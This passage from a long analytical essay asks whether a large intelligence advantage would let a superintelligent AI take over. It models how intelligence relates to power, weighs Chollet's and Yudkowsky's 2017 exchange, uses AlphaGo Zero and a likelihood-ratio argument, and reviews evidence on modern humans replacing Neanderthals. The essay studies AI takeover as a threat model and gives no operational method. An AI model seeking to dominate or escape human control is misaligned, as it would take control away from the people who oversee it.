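Suppose two parties differ in intelligence by $d$ standard deviations and their luck and other advantages are independent. The chance that the more intelligent one has more power is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$, as before, is the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table gives the results for three values of $r$.

| Gap in intelligence | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
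|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| 4 standard deviations | 72% | 81% | 89% |
| 10 standard deviations | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

When two colleagues differ by 15 IQ points, which is a large gap within an office, the smarter one is only slightly more likely than not to be the more powerful. If the same rule holds for a gap of ten standard deviations, the smarter side is almost certain to be more powerful. So a big enough advantage in intelligence can nearly always win even if intelligence barely matters among people.

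Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a forum post that sets out the sceptical case, supposes that a far more intelligent AI system might succeed in an important decision 48 percent of the time where a human would succeed 45 percent of the time. Its reason is that too much of what matters is impossible for anyone to know. Over 1,000 separate and equally important decisions, though, the AI system would have more successes than the human about 91 percent of the time. Someone replying to the post compared this to an Einstein learning chess against five-year-olds, where Einstein might lose a couple of games before a trend appeared. The comparison assumes that there are many games. If most of a party's power depends on one or two decisions, such as whether to start a war, the advantage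 stays at about three percentage points.

### Beyond the data

The 99 percent figure depends on the slope staying at 0.3 far outside the range where anyone has measured it. Among people the slope seems fairly steady, since the pay of Swedish chief executives kept rising with test scores even among the highest scorers. But suppose it stays steady only up to four standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, and each further standard deviation brings half as much power as the one before. However intelligent an AI system was, it would then gain at most 0.3 standard deviations of power over a person at that level, and its chance of having more power would be about 59 percent. The data on people would look the same if the slope stayed constant, but the chance would then be 99 percent for a gap of ten standard deviations.

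The slope could also get steeper. For example, an agent may get none of the benefit of a ten-step plan until it can carry out all ten steps. Returns to intelligence probably diminish on some tasks and not on others, and a correlation among people can't show what happens above the highest human scores.

Even the phrase "ten standard deviations" is doubtful. On a bell curve, about one person in $10^{23}$ would score that high, so no sample could be large enough to establish where such a score lies. IQ scores only rank people, so the step from 100 to 115 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 235 to 250. Extending the slope requires a measure of intelligence with equal steps, which nobody has.

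Having more power than one other party is also much less than having control. In the model, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence has an expected power three standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds. They would very probably be more powerful than an average person. But the most powerful of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the chance of outranking that person is only about one in 4,000. Overcoming everyone acting together would take even more power than outranking each person individually.

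The model does not estimate the risk from AI, because an AI system could have advantages or handicaps that no person has, and the model treats these as noise that follows the human pattern. But in this model, a large gap in intelligence is nearly decisive between two individuals and almost useless for ruling the world. People who think a superintelligent machine would take over need to assume a steeper slope, a much larger gap or some advantage other than intelligence.

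### Measurement error and selection

The value of 0.3 is itself uncertain, and some of the errors in it have a known direction.

Mistakes in measuring intelligence make it look less useful than it is. If some people score high because they guessed well, the high-scoring group will include people of ordinary ability, and its average success will be lower than that of people who really have high ability. This lowers both the correlation and the slope. Mistakes in measuring the outcome, such as wrongly recorded incomes, lower the correlation but leave the slope in dollars per IQ point unchanged on average. In the model, power is in standard deviations, so both kinds of mistake lower $r$.

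Measurement error could make the correlation look much weaker than it is, because a salary or a job title is a crude measure of power. Suppose 90 percent of the variation in test scores reflected real differences in intelligence, but only half of the variation in recorded power reflected real differences in power. A true correlation of 0.45 would then appear as 0.3. If one party were four standard deviations more intelligent than the other, its chance of having more power would be 81 percent at a correlation of 0.3 and 92 percent at 0.45.

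Selection can distort the figures in other ways. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 pairs of test scores and job results with a correlation of 0.60. When they kept only the half with the highest test scores, the correlation fell to about 0.40, but the slope did not change. When they kept only the half with the best job results, the correlation fell to about 0.41 and the slope flattened. The slope flattens because this selection removes the low scorers who did badly and keeps those who did well because they had other advantages.

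Strict selection can even make the better of two tests look worse. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the test used to pick recruits correlates at 0.50 with performance, and a weaker test correlates at 0.45. Among the top 5 percent of scorers on the first test, its correlation with performance drops to 0.21, while the weaker test's drops only to 0.30.

These effects matter most in studies of people who already lead. Judge and colleagues' correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and rated effectiveness comes from comparing leaders with other leaders, who owe their positions partly to earlier success. If leaders' scores vary two-thirds as widely as everyone's, and employers selected them on test scores alone, the corrected figure would be about 0.25. Because employers also select on results, the true figure may be even higher. The Swedish records have much less of this problem because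 the army tested nearly all young men.

Famous examples can cause the opposite error. The forum post points out that someone who infers the power of intelligence from a brilliant billionaire overlooks millions of people who are about as clever and have ordinary careers. Family background can also inflate the estimate, though the comparisons between Swedish siblings suggest this effect is minor.

The 0.3 correlation is more likely to understate than overstate how much intelligence helps people, mainly because researchers measure power so badly. But even raising it by half, to 0.45, matters less than how steeply power rises with intelligence outside the human range.

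### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known argument from the careers of exceptionally intelligent people. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he disputed the idea that an AI system slightly smarter than people could design a smarter one, and that repeating this process would produce machines far smarter than people. He argued that if the brain were the decisive factor in solving problems, people with extreme IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would "take over the world", but they don't. He concluded that a person's surroundings limit what that person can achieve, and that a superhuman AI brain in a human body would probably do no better than a smart person does today.

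Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. The reply to this argument begins with a quip by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These men solved problems that had defeated everyone else, which Chollet said geniuses fail to do, but he was right that they don't take over the world. Barak, in his response to Chollet, agreed that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who had little influence as an adult.

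The model predicts what Chollet observed. Someone with an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above average in intelligence but would on average be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in power. That is more power than about 88 percent of people have, but far short of world domination. Such a person's chance of reaching the one-in-a-million level of power is only about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the usual chance. Chollet was right that exceptional intelligence does not reliably bring people exceptional power, but with the same slope, a far larger gap in intelligence could be decisive.

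Yudkowsky's main objection was that people differ too little for their careers to show what is possible. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times as fast. He also could not have had a complex mental ability that others lacked altogether. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build the ability up. Complex abilities must therefore exist in nearly everyone, and people are like cars of the same model with minor differences in size and trim.

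The similarity of human brains is a good reason to think that minds much better than Einstein's are possible, but a worse reason to think that people are nearly equal in ability. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues against the idea that AI must pass quickly from the level of the slowest person to that of the cleverest. Grace imagined a yard full of rocket cars with the same design, some of which go at hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move because something is broken. Human brains could be like that if many of the differences between them come from harmful mutations. She also pointed out that a dead person's brain is very similar to a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass the living. Because similar designs can perform very differently, the defenders' reply that people are too alike needs evidence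 about performance, not just about shared genes.

Yudkowsky also asked why the argument would not apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon, so the best member of one species sets no limit on what another species can do. How much of the credit belongs to individual human brains and how much to knowledge accumulated over thousands of years is a separate question. Chollet thought most of it belonged to the accumulated knowledge.

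Another of Chollet's objections would undermine the model itself. He denied that general intelligence exists, saying that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being a human. If he is right, there is no single scale on which an AI system could be ten units above people. Yudkowsky answered by comparing methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73 percent chance, a better one learns any coin's bias from its past flips, and a person can also notice that a coin is alternating between heads and tails. Each copes with more kinds of coin than the one before. This is a convincing ranking from less to more general, and it is enough to make sense of "more intelligent than a human". But a ranking doesn't measure distances, so we can't use it to work out how far along the slope a given machine would be.

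### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's most concrete example was AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. He wrote that no person could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero did the equivalent in three days.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. The program began with the rules and random moves. A neural network estimated which moves in each position were promising and who would win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. After each batch of games against itself, the program adjusted the network to match the moves the search had chosen and to predict the actual winners, which made the next search stronger.

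After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was playing better Go within a day.

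Go also has a scale that extends beyond the best human. Elo ratings measure skill in a game, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75 percent of the time. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. With that gap, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000.

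The example disproves the general rule that the range of human performance limits what any mind can do. It is weaker evidence about power, for two reasons. First, Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. Barak and Edelman point out that a program can try a move in a game, see what follows and return to the same position, which nobody can do with a company or a war. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to use similar methods on other "structured problems", such as protein folding. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, another field where a computer can check whether an attempt has worked.

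The other reason is that skill at Go leads directly to winning at Go. The players start equal, nobody can bring allies, and luck hardly matters. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can far surpass people in ability, which Chollet's argument gave reason to doubt. It doesn't show how much power such an advantage brings when the other side has armies, money and the law.

### How much von Neumann's career proves

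Yudkowsky's last point concerned the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met. Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that von Neumann's career could have been just as it was even if a mind with a brain 100 times as large as his, running a million times as fast and better at every human talent, could do almost anything it liked. His career is therefore weak evidence about whether such a mind would be that powerful.

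A likelihood ratio makes this precise. Let $E$ be the observation that the most intelligent people do not dominate everyone else. The ratio compares how probable $E$ would be if far greater intelligence were *not* decisive with how probable it would be if it were:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{not decisive})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{decisive})}$$

The updated odds on Chollet's side are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If von Neumann's career is equally likely in both kinds of world, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

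The ratio cannot be exactly 1, though. If people with the highest IQs had ruled the world throughout history, Yudkowsky could have cited that as strong support for his view, so the fact that they haven't must count at least slightly against it. In some of the worlds where far greater intelligence is decisive, even human differences in intelligence are decisive, and $E$ rules out most of those worlds.

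How far the ratio exceeds 1 depends on how likely such worlds seemed beforehand. Suppose $E$ has a probability of 95 percent if far greater intelligence is not decisive, 95 percent if intelligence is decisive only over gaps larger than those among people, and 10 percent if it is decisive among people too. Someone who considered the last two possibilities equally likely would get a ratio of about 1.8, which would raise an initial 50 percent confidence in Chollet's side to 64 percent. Someone who thought the larger-gap possibility four times as likely as the other would get a ratio of about 1.2 and end up at 55 percent. These numbers are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make the ratio large.

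Adding more geniuses to the list would not help much. Thousands of them show that von Neumann was not just unlucky, but they all come from the same narrow part of the scale. A ratio near 1 does not support Yudkowsky's side either, because anyone who thinks human careers reveal little about far greater minds also cannot use Newton and Einstein as evidence of what those minds could do.

Chollet's evidence is stronger against claims about a less intelligent machine, such as the claim that an AI system only a little more intelligent than von Neumann would dominate humanity through intelligence alone. Von Neumann's own lead over nearly everyone was almost as large, so if the claim were true, his failure to dominate would be surprising. If the probability of that failure were 20 percent if the claim is true and 95 percent if it is false, the ratio would be almost 5, enough to raise someone's confidence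 that the claim is false from 50 percent to 83 percent. Grace had a similar case in mind.

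## How modern humans replaced Neanderthals and how far their abilities differed

Modern humans and Neanderthals met several times over roughly 200,000 years, and Neanderthals outlasted all but the final wave of newcomers. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans began to settle Europe. The first premise of the argument from hominins is that when populations with a larger gap in ability met, the more able one replaced the other. The evidence that modern humans replaced Neanderthals in this last encounter is good, but the evidence of a gap in ability is much weaker because nobody has tested Neanderthals' abilities directly.

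### Encounters without replacement

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago, and the earliest sign of contact is in their DNA. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) traces some Neanderthal ancestry to relatives of early modern humans who mixed with them about 200,000 years ago. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper proposing that an early expansion of modern humans explains where Neanderthals came from, cites an estimate that this mixing contributed about 5 percent of Neanderthal ancestry, a larger share than Neanderthals later left in people alive today. Neanderthals survived for well over 100,000 years after this mixing.

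Modern humans also lived in what is now Israel between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, where they buried their dead and wore ornaments. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, note that all known fossils from the region between 80,000 and 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal. Modern humans may have been there too, but no one has found their bones. If they were absent, Neanderthals held the region for about 30,000 years after the first modern humans disappeared from it.

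The earliest claimed date for modern humans in Europe rests on a child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin in southern France, found in a layer about 54,000 years old. In *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens*, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) point out that France has no other trace of modern humans for at least the next 12,000 years.

The best-studied of these early groups lived at Ranis in Germany. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, identified modern human bones there. *Stable isotopes show Homo sapiens dispersed into cold steppes ~45,000 years ago* (2024) used horse teeth from the cave to show that these people coped with severe cold. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, sequenced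 the DNA of six people from Ranis. A woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, 230 kilometres away, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them. The population had only about 300 breeding adults and has no known descendants. Most of the other modern humans from before 40,000 years ago whose DNA geneticists have sequenced, from Bulgaria, Romania and Siberia, also contributed little or no ancestry to later people.

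If Neanderthals were innately less capable than modern humans, they were presumably less capable 100,000 years ago too. So either modern humans became more capable after that, or a gap in ability was not enough by itself for them to replace Neanderthals.

### The last encounter

The people who stayed made a style of stone tool that archaeologists call Protoaurignacian. Djakovic and colleagues estimated when these people arrived in France and northern Spain and when Neanderthals vanished from the region. Archaeologists almost never find the first or last member of a population, so the researchers used the spacing between known finds. If the latest finds are a few centuries apart, for example, the last survivor probably lived a few centuries after the most recent one.

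Djakovic and colleagues estimate from 66 radiocarbon dates that modern humans arrived about 42,500 years ago and that Neanderthals disappeared between 40,900 and 40,500 years ago. The two populations would then have shared the region for 1,400 to 2,200 years, or roughly 50 to 75 generations. The estimate depends on modern humans having made all the Protoaurignacian tools. It also cannot show whether the two groups met, because a few thousand people spread over an area that size could have missed each other for a long time.

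Elsewhere, *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying* (2023) found at least 3,300 years of overlap between the two populations' tools along the upper Danube, but hardly any in northern Europe. Sümer and colleagues give at least 5,000 years for the continent as a whole. All these dates are near the limit of radiocarbon dating, so they could shift by some centuries.

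### Interbreeding

Everyone whose ancestors come mainly from outside Africa gets about 2 to 3 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The length of the inherited stretches shows when the two populations mixed. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has one full set of Neanderthal chromosomes. In each later generation the paired chromosomes swap pieces, which cuts the Neanderthal stretches shorter. After $t$ generations their average length is roughly

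$$\frac{100}{t} \text{ centimorgans}$$

where a centimorgan is a stretch of DNA with about a 1 percent chance of being cut in any one generation. After 80 generations, the average stretch is about 1.25 centimorgans long.

People who lived soon after the mixing have longer stretches of Neanderthal DNA, which give a more precise date. Sümer and colleagues estimated that the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň lived 56 to 98 generations after it. At 29 years per generation, that is 1,600 to 2,800 years, which puts the mixing between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. That range falls within the one found by Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, who compared more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and found a single long period of mixing, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago.

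Almost all the genetic traces of mixing between the two groups are in modern humans. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports that geneticists have read the DNA of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All of them had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. But none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 10,000 years before they disappeared had a recent modern human ancestor. Mixed children may have grown up mostly among modern humans, or the mixing may have affected only a few local Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

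Interbreeding is some evidence against a very wide gap in ability, because children with a Neanderthal parent grew up, found partners and raised children, apparently in modern human groups. Modern humans therefore absorbed some Neanderthals, though the small share of Neanderthal DNA in people today suggests that absorption explains only a small part of the replacement.

### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

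Denisovans lived in Asia and were related to Neanderthals. Geneticists first recognised them from a finger bone in a Siberian cave, and only a handful of their fossils have turned up since. They also interbred with modern humans. Everyone with Denisovan ancestry also has the Neanderthal ancestry that Sümer and colleagues dated to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, so the mixing with Denisovans must have come later. The youngest known Denisovan bone, a rib from the Tibetan Plateau, is between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. Nobody knows when the last Denisovans died or who was living nearby at the time.

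*Homo floresiensis* was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain was about a third the size of ours, so it may well have differed from us in ability more than Neanderthals did. *Revised stratigraphy and chronology for Homo floresiensis at Liang Bua in Indonesia* (Sutikna et al., 2016) dated its youngest bones to about 60,000 years ago and its youngest stone tools to about 50,000. Modern humans were in the region by around then, but no site shows the two together and nobody has recovered DNA from *Homo floresiensis*. Modern humans may therefore never have met the species for which a large gap in ability is most plausible. Only the Neanderthals left enough evidence to examine both how modern humans replaced them and how far their abilities differed from ours.

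### Brains

Neanderthal brains were slightly larger than ours on average, but brain volume is a poor guide to ability. Among living people, its correlation with test scores is only about 0.2, and men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's although the two sexes get similar scores. Brain volume is also a poor guide across species. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026), about a small-brained hominin from southern Africa, mentions that lemurs do as well as larger-brained primates on many tests of problem-solving.

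Claims of a Neanderthal deficit usually start from shape instead. Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while ours are rounder. In 2018 the biomechanics researcher Naomichi Ogihara and his colleagues digitally stretched an average living human brain to fit inside the skulls of four Neanderthals and four early modern humans. The reconstructed Neanderthal brains had a smaller cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contributes to language and memory as well as movement. The team suggested this might have put Neanderthals at a disadvantage.

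Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked whether differences of that size are unusual. They applied a similar method to brain scans of 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European descent. In nine of 13 brain regions, these two groups differed from each other more than Neanderthals had differed from early modern humans. Researchers don't generally regard such differences between living populations as evolutionarily significant.

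Schoenemann and colleagues also estimated what the Neanderthal differences would mean for cognition, and got a gap of 0.14 standard deviations at most. On the IQ scale that would be about two points. The estimate is so small because brain anatomy predicts ability so weakly. If a brain region were 0.7 standard deviations smaller in Neanderthals, and its size had a correlation of 0.2 with some ability, the expected difference in that ability would be

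$$0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14 \text{ standard deviations}$$

One of the largest differences was in anatomy linked to attention and impulse control. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* (2026) quotes Schoenemann as saying that even if the anatomical differences are real, "the implied cognitive differences would be very small".

This is the only numerical estimate of the gap, and it has two weaknesses. Reconstructing a Neanderthal brain by stretching a modern one assumes that the two had the same layout, so the method would miss any differences in wiring or in how regions divided the work. The calculation also applies a slope measured among living people to Neanderthals. A difference in how brains develop could matter a great deal, even if small differences in size may matter little among people whose brains all develop in the same way. Extending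 a human slope to a superintelligent machine involves the same kind of guess.

Ogihara still thinks there was a tiny gap in intelligence between Neanderthals and modern humans. In *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026), he says that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. Schoenemann told Cottier that he doubted anyone would notice a difference if Neanderthals were alive today. They disagree about whether a small gap could have had large effects, but neither argues for a large gap.

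### Genes

Nearly all living people share protein changes that Neanderthals lacked, but these affect fewer than a hundred proteins. To study their effects, biologists can put the older version of an affected gene into human cells, or the modern version into an animal.

One of these genes is *TKTL1*, whose modern version differs from the Neanderthal one by a single building block of the protein. Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, put each version into the developing brains of mouse embryos. Only the modern version increased the number of a type of stem cell that produces neurons. The researchers also grew organoids, pea-sized clumps of brain tissue, from human stem cells. Organoids with the older version had fewer of the neuron-producing stem cells and made fewer neurons.

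Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri replied in a 2023 comment that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. Such people are very rare, and nobody has shown that they think differently from everyone else. The experiments are good evidence that the change affects how neurons form in the laboratory. But Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, so other genes must have made up for any shortfall in growth.

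The evidence on *NOVA1*, a gene that regulates many others in the brain, is more contested. *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment* (Trujillo, Rice and colleagues, 2021) found that organoids with the Neanderthal version were smaller and had rougher surfaces. Maricic, Helmbrecht and colleagues objected later that year that the gene editing might have accidentally deleted a copy of the gene in some of the cells, which could explain the result. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) found that giving mice the modern human version changed both the calls of pups and the courtship calls of adult males. The gene therefore seems to affect vocal behaviour in mice, but this doesn't show that Neanderthals spoke less well.

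The effect of a single gene variant can mislead us about how Neanderthal brains differed from ours. In work from November 2026, Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo found that people who carry a certain Neanderthal variant have a slightly smaller occipital lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. About 20 percent of people with European ancestry carry it, according to *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026). Someone who knew only this effect would guess that Neanderthals had smaller occipital lobes than we do, but theirs were larger, according to National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026).

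Some long stretches of the human genome contain almost no Neanderthal DNA in anyone, and Sümer and colleagues showed that most of these gaps had formed within about 80 generations of the mixing. Natural selection must have removed Neanderthal variants there because they harmed people of mixed ancestry. One gap surrounds *FOXP2*, a gene important for speech, but this does not show that Neanderthals had a handicap in language. Hawks notes in *Many people have a little Neandertal in the brain. Does it matter?* that the part of the gene that codes for the protein is identical in Neanderthals and some living people. The harmful variants must therefore lie elsewhere in the region, and they could as easily have reduced fertility as impaired speech.

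### Tools, fire and ornaments

Archaeological evidence of what Neanderthals did is a better guide to their abilities than the shape of their skulls. Villa and Roebroeks examined 11 explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance, most of which credit modern humans with some advantage, such as better weapons, a wider diet, larger social networks or full language. They compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier writers had often compared Neanderthals with the later Europeans who painted caves, who may have achieved more because they had more accumulated knowledge, not greater ability.

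Their most striking example is glue. Neanderthals were making pitch from birch bark 200,000 years ago. The glue that some archaeologists treat as a sign of abstract reasoning in modern humans dates from about 70,000 years ago, when people in South Africa attached stone points to handles with a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and ochre, which they dried carefully by a fire. In the pitch-making process that Villa and Roebroeks describe, the bark has to reach 340 to 400°C with almost no oxygen, which modern experimenters have found difficult without airtight pots. Villa and Roebroeks admit that nobody knows exactly how Neanderthals made pitch, so a simpler method is possible.

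The evidence for fire goes back further, to a site in eastern England about 400,000 years old. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes heated clay found there, along with fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck. The people who lit those fires left no bones at the site, but they were probably early Neanderthals.

Neanderthals also collected eagle claws, apparently as ornaments, and used coloured pigments before modern humans settled in Europe. They hunted large animals in varied landscapes, and at several sites they ate fish, birds, rabbits and plants. Their tools changed over time, contrary to the claim that they stayed the same for 200,000 years. European tool styles of the late Neanderthal period lasted about 30,000 years each, while one modern human style in southern Africa lasted 20,000 years or more. Both populations changed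 their tools extremely slowly by today's standards.

The two populations also behaved alike where they lived close together. Ancient Origins' *Study Reveals 59,000 Years Ago Neanderthals and Modern Humans Exchanged Cultures* (2026) reports on excavations at Üçağızlı II Cave in southern Turkey, where İsmail Baykara and his colleagues found strikingly similar behaviour in both populations and think the two exchanged techniques. If so, each was able to learn techniques from the other, though they may not have been equally able to invent them.

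The most advanced objects that archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals are the most disputed. The Châtelperronian tools of France and northern Spain include long blades and were found with bone tools and pendants. The only human remains that Djakovic and colleagues accept from the layers containing these tools are Neanderthal. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, however, mention a bone from one such layer that other researchers attribute to a modern human. Some archaeologists think that Neanderthals copied the ornaments from arriving modern humans or that the objects slipped down from higher layers.

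Ranis shows why such attributions are risky. For decades, nobody knew whether Neanderthals or modern humans had made the leaf-shaped points found there and at other sites across northern Europe. DNA from bones in the same layers then showed that modern humans had made them. If archaeologists could not tell the two populations apart by their tools, the tools did not show an obvious difference in skill. And if archaeologists assign each sophisticated tool to modern humans by default, they will find a gap in ability that comes from their own assumption.

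### The case for a real difference

Villa and Roebroeks found no good evidence that Neanderthals were inferior, but this does not show equal ability. Some of the claims they reject could still be true. For example, modern humans may have brought the bow or the spear-thrower out of Africa, but wood rarely survives that long. A difference in grammar would have left no remains. Villa and Roebroeks also accept that some things Neanderthals did only occasionally, such as making very small blades, became far more common among modern humans.

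Researchers who defend a difference in ability think this frequency matters. The archaeologists Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge have long argued that Neanderthals thought differently from modern humans, while João Zilhão has argued that the two were indistinguishable. Their dispute turned personal. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports that Zilhão blames his opponents' view on Victorian ideas of progress, while Wynn's side blames his on an extreme form of social justice theory. The paper's survey of 216 researchers found no link between political attitudes and views on why Neanderthals disappeared.

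Wynn's side claims less than its critics sometimes suppose. Vaesen and colleagues first wrote that Wynn and his co-authors thought modern humans "markedly exceeded" Neanderthals in cognitive sophistication, but withdrew this wording in a correction the next month. The paper now says Wynn and his co-authors claim that the differences were large enough for natural selection to act on, which could be true of a difference of a few IQ points.

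*Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* (2020) reports that the palaeontologist Chris Stringer, who used to see a major gap in behaviour between Neanderthals and modern humans, also now thinks the gap has narrowed but not closed. The review criticises researchers who assume that the survivors must have been superior and so look for some small difference.

The defenders' best evidence is later art and ornaments. From about 40,000 years ago, modern humans in Europe carved figurines and made flutes, and nobody has found anything comparable from Neanderthals. But modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years by then without leaving figurines or flutes either. Unless their brains changed late, as the archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed, they were capable of making such things for most of their history but didn't. What a population makes also depends on how many people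 there are to invent things and pass them on.

### Group size

Neanderthals were fewer than modern humans, and DNA shows this more clearly than campsites do. Each person inherits two copies of the genome, and the copies differ more in people from large populations. In a population of constant size, the share of positions at which they differ is about

$$H \approx 4N\mu$$

where $N$ is the number of breeding adults and $\mu$ is the mutation rate, about 1.25 in 100 million per generation. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues measured about 1.5 differences per 10,000 positions in a Neanderthal from Goyet in Belgium. Sümer and colleagues found 7 to 8 in the early modern humans from Ranis and Zlatý kůň. These figures correspond to about 3,000 and 15,000 breeding adults. They are long-run averages which small populations in the distant past pull down, so they should not be read as a census of either population.

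The first modern humans in central Europe, however, belonged to a population about as small and isolated as that of their Neanderthal contemporaries. Long stretches where a person's two copies of the genome are identical indicate that the parents shared recent ancestors. These stretches made up 5 to 7 percent of the genome in the two best-preserved individuals from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, and 7 percent in a Neanderthal from Croatia who lived at about the same time.

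Not all Neanderthals lived in tiny inbred bands, either. Two Neanderthals from Siberia had parents or recent ancestors who were close relatives, and many researchers took this to be typical. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no such pattern in 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France, whose groups seem to have been larger or better connected. Benjamin Peter, one of the study's researchers, said the population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*).

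Numbers and connections affect what a population can do, but they say nothing about how clever its members are.

### How large the gap could have been

Strong evidence shows that Neanderthals had brains as large as ours in skulls of a different shape. It also shows that they made pitch, hunted large animals, had children with modern humans, and had a smaller long-run population than modern humans did. Some genes probably affected brain development differently in the two populations, though nobody knows what this meant for behaviour.

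A very wide gap in ability, perhaps five standard deviations, is hard to reconcile with the archaeological record. A gap of half a standard deviation, or even a whole one, might leave no trace archaeologists could recognise. The evidence therefore cannot establish whether the two populations were equally able or, if not, which was more able.

The argument from hominins works only if the gap between Neanderthals and modern humans was larger than the gaps among living people. Otherwise, Neanderthals would be no better a guide to AI than living people are. Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average, or 1.1 standard deviations. The gap that Schoenemann and colleagues predict between the two populations is at most an eighth of that. If their prediction were correct, and both populations varied as widely as people do today, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore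 a randomly chosen Neanderthal only about 54 percent of the time.

The most plausible way for the gap to have been large is that all modern humans had some ability, such as full grammar, that no Neanderthal had. Such a difference in kind could not be expressed in IQ points, and it could matter more than any difference among living people. Nothing found so far rules it out, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the review of ornaments, glue and tools removed much of the evidence people used to cite.

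People who believe modern humans were much more capable than Neanderthals therefore infer this mostly from what happened afterwards, when modern humans spread across the world and Neanderthals died out. They may be right, but anyone who reasons this way cannot then use the Neanderthals as independent evidence that large gaps in ability lead to replacement.

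## Whether a difference in intelligence caused the replacement

Modern humans could have been more intelligent than Neanderthals and still have replaced them for some other reason. Researchers have built models in which Neanderthals disappear because of modern humans' richer culture, steady migration, bad luck in a small population, competition for scarce food, or interbreeding. None of these models requires modern humans to have had better minds. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument from hominins, that the gap in ability caused the replacement.

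### How one population squeezes out another

Several of the models build on a pair of equations that ecologists use for species competing for the same resources. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals by modern*, write them with Neanderthals as population 1 and modern humans as population 2:

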